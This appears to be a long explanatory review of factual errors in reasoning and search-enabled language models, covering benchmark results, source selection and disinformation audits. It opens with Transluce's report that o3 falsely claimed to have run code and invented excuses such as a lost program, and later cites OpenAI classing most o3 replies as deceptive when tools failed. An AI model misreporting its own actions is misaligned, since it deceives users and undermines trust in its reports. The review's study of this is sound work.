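A model can also make false claims about its own actions. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which describes conversations in which o3 claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. After finding this behaviour by hand, the team built an automated investigator from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to hold many more conversations with o3 and other models. The team then used automated classifiers and an analysis tool called Docent to search the transcripts for false claims.

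A user asked o3 for a random prime number, and o3 gave one that it claimed to have checked with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error and said it had lost the real prime when it closed the program. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT".

The earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini also made such claims, and OpenAI's reasoning models made them more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Because the investigator was trying to provoke false claims, its results don't show how often the models make them in ordinary use.

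Transluce proposed several causes but didn't test them. Some could affect any assistant. Pretraining may lead a model to produce a plausible account of running code, human raters may reward claims they can't check, and a model may go along with a user who assumes it has a tool. Others apply mainly to reasoning models. Rewards for correct final answers may encourage guessing, and a model trained with a code tool may behave as if it still had one.

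Transluce's most distinctive suggestion is that o3 may make up accounts of its earlier work because it no longer has access to its reasoning. In a conversation, OpenAI's o-series models receive the earlier messages but not the chains of thought behind them. If a user asks how o3 found its prime number, o3 has to either admit that it no longer has the reasoning or make up a plausible history. This could explain the lost program and the copying error, but not the original claim, because o3 still had access to its reasoning when it wrote that reply. A direct test would keep the earlier reasoning available and count how many of the excuses disappeared.

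Later experiments with small open models support the suggestion that training is partly responsible. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as a clock, but gave the models no tools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of its replies. Reinforcement learning on tool use raised this to 41.4% when the model acted directly and to 90.2% when it had to reason first. Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the rate.

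Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning itself. However, the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better, earning a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28 for the model that didn't, so it may have invented more tools partly because it had learned more tool use. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, without further training, also raised the rate. With no tools available, it rose slightly, from 4.1% to 5.4%. With one irrelevant tool available, the share of replies that misused it or invented another rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. These experiments did not include o3.

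### Which questions each effect governs

When a question depends on a single fact, reasoning helps most if the model has stored the fact but can't easily recall it, such as a detail from a little-read Wikipedia article or a familiar fact asked in reverse. Reasoning helps even more when a question combines several stored facts. On FRAMES, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% at minimal reasoning effort to 64.9% at low effort.

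When a model's weights don't contain a fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, reasoning without search can change little except whether the model answers. Invented support does the most harm here because the model has no stored fact that could contradict it. The same is true of questions about what the model did earlier in a conversation, unless a record is still in its context.

PersonQA probably includes questions about facts the models have stored and facts they haven't. o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 and also more incorrectly, as one would expect if reasoning helped it recall some facts and led it to guess at others. OpenAI hasn't published PersonQA results at different lengths of reasoning, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

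## How much web search lowers error rates

Web pages can supply facts that a model's weights don't contain and that reasoning therefore can't provide. In August 2025, OpenAI measured how much this helps by giving its reasoning models the same long-answer tests with browsing off and on. The tests were the FActScore biographies and the two halves of LongFact, one on broad concepts and one on specific objects.

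OpenAI used o3 to grade every model, including o3 itself. One instance of o3 listed the factual claims in an answer. Other instances looked up the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. The table gives the share of wrong claims, first without browsing and then with it.

| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
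| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |

The table matches figures to models by the order of the legends in OpenAI's charts. The o3 row also fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, since o3's figure is more than five times gpt-5-thinking's in all six comparisons.

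Search helped most with biographies. OpenAI found that almost a quarter of the claims in o3's biographies were wrong without browsing and 5.7% were wrong with it, a fall of about three quarters. On concepts, o3's error rate fell by only about a quarter. A biography depends on dates, places and job titles that may appear on very few pages, so o3 often wouldn't have stored them. Many pages discuss any broad concept, so o3's errors about concepts probably had less to do with missing facts.

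With browsing on, o3's three error rates were between 4.5% and 5.7%. On the same tests, gpt-5-thinking's were 1% or less, so most of o3's remaining errors came from the model itself rather than from mistakes in web pages or by the grader. If errors were independent, browsing would lower o3's chance of making at least one error in a ten-claim biography from 94% to 44%. For gpt-5-thinking with browsing, the chance would be about 10%.

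Search also nearly eliminated the differences between large and small models of the same generation. Without search, o4-mini made far more errors in biographies than o3, but with search it did slightly better than o3 on all three tests. gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking had nearly the same error rates with search. But the difference between generations remained. Even without search, gpt-5-thinking had a lower error rate on every test than o3 had with search. OpenAI's 2026 hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol can't be compared with these results because OpenAI published so few details of the test it used.

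OpenAI also tested GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, without browsing. Its error rates were 0.9% and 1.1% on the two halves of LongFact and 5.6% on FActScore. So o3 needed the web to write biographies about as accurately as GPT-4o wrote them from memory. These rates don't show how much each model wrote, and GPT-4o may have kept to safer facts.

Only o4-mini's error rate on concepts rose with browsing, from 2.3% to 3.1%, but a change that small may be noise.

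The method may also slightly overstate how much search reduces errors. If a model repeats a mistake from a popular web page and the grader finds the same page, the grader counts the mistake as true.

### Errors that remained in ChatGPT

OpenAI also checked answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. It used a grading model with web access to look for minor and major errors in each response.

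| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

Even with web search available, o3 made at least one major false claim in more than one in five responses. OpenAI didn't repeat the test with browsing off, so these figures don't show how much search lowered the error rate. OpenAI's description of the test also doesn't say how often the models searched, and some of o3's errors may have come from answers it gave from memory.

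gpt-5-thinking didn't reach its lower rate by saying very little. By the averages in the table, an o3 response contained about 7.7 correct claims and 1.1 wrong ones, and a gpt-5-thinking response about 7.2 and 0.3. OpenAI's users therefore gave up half a correct claim per response and avoided more than two thirds of the wrong ones.

The absolute rates depend on the grader, and humans who judged the same claims agreed with it only 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the humans had missed. However, a search-enabled checker can miss errors too. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in factual texts and found that web search only partly improved models' ability to detect them. The gap between 22.0% and 4.8% is still much too wide for ordinary grading mistakes to explain,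 unless those mistakes mostly affected one model.

Search fixed much of the problem that PersonQA had exposed in o3, since FActScore also tests facts about people. It reduced errors on familiar subjects much less. On real prompts, o3 and GPT-4o had about the same error rate when both could browse. OpenAI achieved a larger improvement by replacing the model.

Web search also can't reduce errors when the browser fails. In a separate test, OpenAI gave models questions that needed a tool such as a browser, then disabled the tool or made it return error codes. OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI explains that earlier models tended to make up the information when a tool was unreliable.

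### Questions that a single page can answer

Search works best on short factual questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly from memory and 95.1% with web search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites the higher score as evidence that the benchmark is close to saturated. A search version of GPT-4o had already reached 90%. About 3% of the questions are defective, so a perfect model would score around 97%, and gpt-5-thinking may have had only about two points left to gain.

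Web search lowers error rates on SimpleQA largely because of how OpenAI built the benchmark. Human annotators had to find each answer on a web page, so every answer was known to be online. The questions are specific enough to use as search queries almost unchanged, and the answer is usually a name, a date or a number that a model can copy. The questions and answers are also public, so a search could occasionally turn up the answer key.

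Google's FACTS benchmark has separate closed-book and search parts, and its search questions leave more room for error. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-written summary of Google's paper, gives these scores:

| Model | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

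The two parts use different questions, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the effect of search. Gemini's seven-point difference could mean that search barely helped it or that the search questions were harder. The spread between the models can still be compared, and it shrank from 46 points without search to 11 with it. This fits OpenAI's finding that search makes up for differences in stored knowledge.

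Closed-book scores differ partly because models abstain at different rates, and these scores treat an abstention like a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 45% of the closed-book questions, while GPT-5 declined 13% and was right on 64.3% of those it attempted. Search helps a cautious model in two ways, by supplying facts it lacks and by supporting answers it would otherwise withhold.

Even Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 16% of the search questions correctly. When the benchmark supplied the relevant document instead of requiring a search, the three models scored only 62% to 70% for faithfulness to it.

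### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues, mostly at the Swiss university EPFL, built HalluHard to be difficult even for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30.

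Each conversation has three turns. After the model answers the opening question, a second language model plays the user and writes two follow-ups, one per turn. Every prompt outside programming includes an instruction to cite a source inline for each factual statement.

For each response, the judging system then works through these steps:

1. A language model extracts claims together with their citations, and the system picks five at random.
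2. A planning model searches for the cited source, up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. The system downloads web pages and PDFs in full, then selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either answer is no.

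In one example from the paper, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The SimpleQA paper exists and was cited accurately, but it requires answers that do not change over time. The second check matters because a checker that confirmed only that the source exists would have passed this claim.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead reads the whole response and marks it as a hallucination if it installs a package that doesn't exist, imports something a package doesn't contain, or calls a function that doesn't exist.

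To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three citation-based subjects, for up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject. They used all 200 programming questions, which produced 600 responses per model. They ran two models both with and without search. They left out a search-enabled Gemini because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search |
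|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate rose for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and for Opus 4.5 in programming, but with samples of this size both increases could be due to chance, so the safer reading is that search made no difference there. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in programming fell substantially with search, so the web probably does have the relevant information.

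The 30% rate for Opus 4.5 can include true statements, because the judge fails a claim if the source supports only part of it or if any stated detail of the citation is wrong. A true statement with the wrong year in its citation counts as a hallucination in HalluHard but would count as correct in OpenAI's tests. This difference and HalluHard's harder questions explain how Fan and colleagues can report 30% or more while OpenAI reports 1% for a related model.

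Requiring citations probably also exaggerates the benefit of search. Without search, the model had to cite papers and guidelines from memory, which few users would want. It might have made fewer errors if it had been allowed to answer without references.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked over 120 claims about research papers. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, so some of these questions have no clear answer. SAFE, an older automatic method that reads only search snippets, agreed with the students on 81.8%.

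Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately for the questions about research papers.

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed about four fifths of the bad references from both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking. It removed two thirds of the unsupported claims from Opus 4.5, but less than a third from GPT-5.2-thinking. With search on, the rate of unsupported claims nearly equaled the overall hallucination rate for both models, so in almost every remaining hallucination, the cited source didn't support the claim.

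A search result shows that a paper exists and gives its title, but the details are in the full text, which models often don't read. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They also observed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore have come from citing pages that are easier to open and summarise, which may not help a reader who needs the original study.

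#### Later turns and more reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn of conversations about research papers reappeared in later turns. For models without search, the share that reappeared ranged from about 4% for Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

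A repeated reference shows an error carrying over, but at 4% it can't account for much. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for more detail than opening questions, and the models do worst on detail. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of errors carrying over. In programming, where the rates fell over the turns, the researchers point to a change in the questions, from broad requests to build something to narrower ones about fixing one function.

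The researchers varied reasoning effort on the legal questions, without search. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. A little reasoning brought most of the benefit for GPT-5.2, as it had on factual recall. GPT-5.2 also hallucinated less on the legal questions at high effort without search (25.7%) than at its default effort with search (35.6%).

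The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, so extra claims raise it only if they are hallucinated more often than the rest. Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning effort creates more opportunities to hallucinate because it produces longer answers with more references. GPT-5.2 cited 920 different sources at high effort and 647 with no reasoning, but its hallucination rate was lowest when it cited the most, so its extra claims were evidently no worse than the rest.

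### Questions with no answer

In all these tests, search can help because the answer exists somewhere. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, examines what happens when there is no answer to find. Half of its 1,188 questions are unanswerable. Some of these are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched them with answerable questions of similar length and wording.

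Nine models answered the questions with and without search. In the main experiment, they searched a copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. A small language model judged whether each answer was correct or, for unanswerable questions, whether the model abstained, counting a request for clarification as abstention. Its judgments matched human labels 84% of the time.

With search, the models correctly answered an average of 68.8% of answerable questions, up from 55.5%. They abstained on an average of 47.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. Xie and colleagues describe these as changes of 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes.

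Much of the fall in abstention came from Hermes3-3B, a small open model that abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models' abstention rates fell only 2.5 points on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%. (The paper's average of 54.7% without search is about a point higher than the average of its figures for the nine models.) Kimi-K2 and one version of Qwen3 hardly changed. OpenAI's o4-mini, a capable model, abstained only 3.1 points less often with search, down from 52.3% to 49.2%, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose 10.7 points, from 62.5% to 73.2%.

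Xie and colleagues compared four collections of documents using six of the models. With live web search, the models answered 72.3% of questions correctly, the highest share of the four, but abstained on only 46.5% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 50.2% when they searched the current Wikipedia. Searching a 2018 version of Wikipedia lowered accuracy by less than half a point, presumably because few of the questions concerned recent events.

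A plausible reason is that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that there was no answer, such as a statement that something is unknown. People seldom write pages about what nobody knows. The models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when every retrieved document seemed to support some answer, compared with 89% to 99% when every document suggested there was none. The researchers didn't assign the documents at random, though, and questions that turn up clear signs of having no answer may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable.

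Models also kept searching after it had stopped helping. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from 0 to 19, the first search brought a large gain in accuracy, and the gains ended at around seven. Abstention declined as the limit rose. To compare costs, the researchers calculated

cost of a question = g + 0.25x + 500s

where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. They then divided the total cost by the number of correct replies, counting a proper abstention as correct. By this measure, a correct reply cost 176 tokens from GPT-4o-mini without search, 1,020 from o4-mini with search, and 38,900 from OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini. For most models, the costliest replies were those that should have been abstentions.

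The study's claim that reasoning makes this worse has less support. As o4-mini's reasoning effort went from low to high, abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions. The clearest effect was on the cost per correct reply, which nearly tripled, while accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions earlier in the conversation, but not after a series of unanswerable ones. This is another possible explanation for the rise that Fan and colleagues saw over three turns, because a model that has just given two full answers may be more likely to give a third.

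Telling the six models that abstaining was a valid response raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, which more than reversed the drop caused by search. Adding examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases. Expanding the collection with documents that stated why a question had no answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because they ranked too low among the many others for the models to find them.

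### Whether closed-book rates still matter

OpenAI has argued that closed-book tests are of little use for judging products that search by default, and the comparisons partly support this. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower hallucination rate than Opus 4.5 without search but a higher one with it. The ranking of o3 and o4-mini on FActScore also reversed when they could search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 30.6% on the closed-book part of FACTS, but with search it came within five points of GPT-5.

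The argument is weaker for software that doesn't search, which is partly why OpenAI trained GPT-5 to make fewer errors from memory. Businesses may leave search off to save money or time, or to keep confidential questions away from a search engine, and their users then get errors at the closed-book rate.

Memory also affects search-enabled products, because a model may have to decide whether to look something up. That decision is hardest when the model has only partial knowledge of the subject. In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and tended to give false answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure works appear in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess. Models that guess in such cases may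 also fail to search, though the researchers didn't test that.

A closed-book test may predict how often a model will abstain with search better than it predicts how accurate the model will be. In Xie and colleagues' study, search raised accuracy for all nine models, and by more than ten points for most of them, but eight of the nine abstained on unanswerable questions about as often with search as without. Most of them still answered about half of those questions.

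## How search-enabled models choose their sources

Search can correct a model's memory only if it turns up an accurate page. The query, the search engine's ranking and the model's choice of results each narrow what the model sees, and any of them can keep a false or outdated page while dropping an accurate one.

### From query to page

A user's wording can carry over into the model's search query and skew the results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026 and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. If someone asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery and the model searches for those words, pages that repeat the false story will match the query better than pages that report Russian shelling.

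The first results also affect how a reasoning model revises its query. Some systems keep a running summary of their findings so that long searches fit in the model's context. Poudel and colleagues warn that whatever goes into the summary can dominate later searches.

The language of the question matters too. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In Russian and Chinese, the chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time. One likely reason is that searches in those languages return more state-controlled media.

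The search engine then ranks the pages. Older ranking methods favor pages that contain the query's words, especially the rarer ones, while newer methods compare meanings. Neither checks whether a page is true. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) tested both kinds against adversarial pages and measured 19% exposure with BM25, a standard keyword method. Exposure was lower with rankers built on language models, but they took much more computing power to run.

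Finally, the model chooses from the list of results, which tells it little about who wrote a page or when.

### How the sources differ from ordinary search results

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google's ordinary search with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results, typically cited nine pages, about as many as the ten links below them. A version of GPT-4o that always searches typically cited four. GPT-4o with search as an optional tool typically cited none, because it answered most questions without searching.

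The number of pages that search-enabled models cite changes quickly. In a small sample of prompts from June 2026, *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) counted an average of 17.8 cited pages per prompt for ChatGPT, 12.1 for Google, 10.0 for Perplexity and 4.5 for Microsoft's Copilot.

AI search also draws on different sites from ordinary search. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the sites AI Overviews used were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% from the top hundred. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five, although they cited many more pages in total. They favoured commercial health publishers, while the ordinary results contained more pages from governments and academic health systems. The study presents this as initial evidence that AI Overviews use less rigorous sources, but the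 type of publisher is only a rough guide to whether a page is accurate.

Differences in popularity are smaller. In Kirsten and colleagues' data, 38% of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the thousand most visited, compared with 34% for AI Overviews and 35% for GPT-4o with optional search. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), using another traffic list, found that 21.2% of ordinary results and 23.3% of AI Overview sources were outside the top million sites. An obscure site isn't necessarily a bad one. A town council's website has few visitors but is the best source for information about the town's swimming pool.

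The AI systems differ from one another at least as much as they differ from Google. In the June 2026 sample, 509 of 528 cited pages appeared in only one of the four systems. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found Wikipedia in 81% of Google's ordinary result lists, 49% of answers from OpenAI's search and 28% of AI Overviews. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) ranks the discussion site Reddit first on Google's AI search. Readers can therefore learn little about one chatbot's sources from an audit of another's.

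Sources also change over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search. Up to 27% of answers to questions that called for yes, no or neither changed within five minutes.

Published comparisons provide much less evidence about how recent the cited pages are. The closest evidence comes from 100 trending searches that Kirsten and colleagues ran in September 2025. When asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, GPT-4o with optional search answered that he was alive. Most of the systems they tested were ordinary assistants, so the results may not hold for reasoning models, which can search several times before answering.

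### What makes a model prefer one source

Citation counts can't show why a model chose a page, because popular, relevant and well-written pages tend to be the same ones. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of apparent authority. They gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which value was right. The researchers measured the probability of each answer, first without naming any sources and then with a source attached to each table:

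source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

If A is the value in the first table, a positive result means that the model favoured the first table's source over the second's. Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers showed each of 7,440 pairs in both orders.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven ranked both governments and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

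Repetition overturned this order. When one social media user's table appeared twice and a government's table once, the models switched to the user's version, with an average shift of 30 points. When the two copies came from different users, the shift was 34 points, but when a single table carried both users' names, it was only 6. The models responded to the number of copies, and hardly at all to the number of people who agreed. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

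Because nothing distinguishes the two tables, the sensible reply is that the question can't be answered. Most models rarely chose that reply when the researchers offered it as an option. The average probability of choosing it ranged from 0.2% for two OLMo models to 59% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

None of the models in this experiment reasoned before answering. The tables also removed differences in writing style, which may matter on real pages. Earlier work cited by Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer text written by language models and passages that are more relevant to the question.

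### One false page at the top of the results

The best evidence about reasoning models comes from *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), which tested models on four small artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. All the content was invented so that models could not answer from memory, and about 43% of the sites had low credibility by design. The models could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds, and they answered 587 questions ten times each under two conditions. In one, the search tool returned ordinary results. In the other, it put a single false article at the top of the model's first search results. That article contradicted the true answer with invented statistics, studies or quotations.

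| Model | Right, ordinary results | Right, false article first | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |

The three reasoning models in the table lost most of their accuracy, though they kept more of it than GPT-4o did. They searched only slightly more when a false article was present. GPT-5, for example, averaged 6.61 tool calls with the article and 6.45 without it. The models' stated confidence stayed high. People using the same search tool got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, although this was a small sample from one of the four webs.

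Shah and Ozgur suggest that models treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. Their experiment can't confirm this because they didn't try the false article in any other position. They also wrote it specifically for the topic of the question, so its relevance may have mattered as much as its rank. Since no true article contained the whole answer, the false one may also have looked more complete than the true ones. Placing the same article tenth would help separate these explanations.

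The setting was also harsher than most real searches. On a familiar subject, a model's memory might contradict the false page. A commercial product might also include instructions about checking sources, which the researchers did not give the models.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims circulating in the news. Its August 2025 audit used ten claims. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), it tested each claim with a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt that tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts marked each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. Under NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, a reply that repeats the claim with only a note of caution still counts as misinformation.

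Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* gives the first two rows below, and the third is the remainder.

| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Headlines reported that misinformation had doubled, and debunks also rose. The chatbots had stopped declining to answer, so non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false replies rose by 17 points and correct ones by 14. Among replies that took a position, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise reports that answering more prompts and gaining web access made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts but led them to amplify falsehoods on others.

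Each chatbot's score rests on few answers. The Decoder gives error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, which would be three and five wrong answers out of 30 prompts each. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, went from debunking every claim to repeating almost half. The prompts designed to defeat safeguards also test whether a chatbot will write a falsehood on request, which it may do even if its sources are good.

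NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, in January 2026 and found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The test claims change with the news, so a fall from 35% to 28% doesn't prove that chatbots improved. NewsGuard also tests chatbots as products, so it's hard to tell whether the results apply to reasoning models or to ordinary assistants.

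In September 2026, NewsGuard audited the sources cited in 168 answers about US elections from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. These answers can still be accurate, so the 48.2% figure isn't an error rate. Novaknown points out that NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

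In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access and, unlike most audits, compared them with ordinary search. They asked 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were worded neutrally and half as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed a monastery.

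The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search to challenge a false story. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. NPR used a lenient standard for ordinary search, counting a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Someone who read only the top link might have been misled more often.

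Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and said the queries were rare. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to review the sources. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Anthropic responded that it designed Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources have a particular viewpoint.

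### The Pravda network

Some publishers produce false pages in bulk. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites, republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI* puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and The Decoder cites an estimate of under a thousand daily visitors for one of the sites.

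In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false stories in 33% of answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" language models by filling their training data and search results with propaganda. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, models gave extra weight to repeated text even when every copy came from one source, which suggests how this grooming could work.

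*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard misinformation journal, disputes NewsGuard's conclusion. In April 2025, the study tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with 13 prompts, each run four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the falsehood. The study criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for classing some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim.

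The study attributes the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects that reliable publishers have barely covered. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrowly worded prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from prompts the researchers modelled on obscure Pravda stories. By those counts, the three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations.

This is good evidence that competition from reliable pages matters, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it planned to. According to the study, someone could also create a void on purpose. Reliable coverage doesn't always keep misinformation out of chatbots' answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave it misinformation about online claims both before and after it published its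 own articles on them.

Pravda material can also reach a chatbot through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as references. A chatbot that relies on an article with such a reference could repeat the network's claims while citing only Wikipedia.

### An accurate reading of a bad source

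A case from July 2026 shows how a model can read a page correctly and still give a false answer. The British think tank Demos studied articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a self-described human rights group founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian Wagner Group. Both the US and the EU have sanctioned the foundation. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that when Demos asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini about allegations that processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops, the model cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that the story was true.

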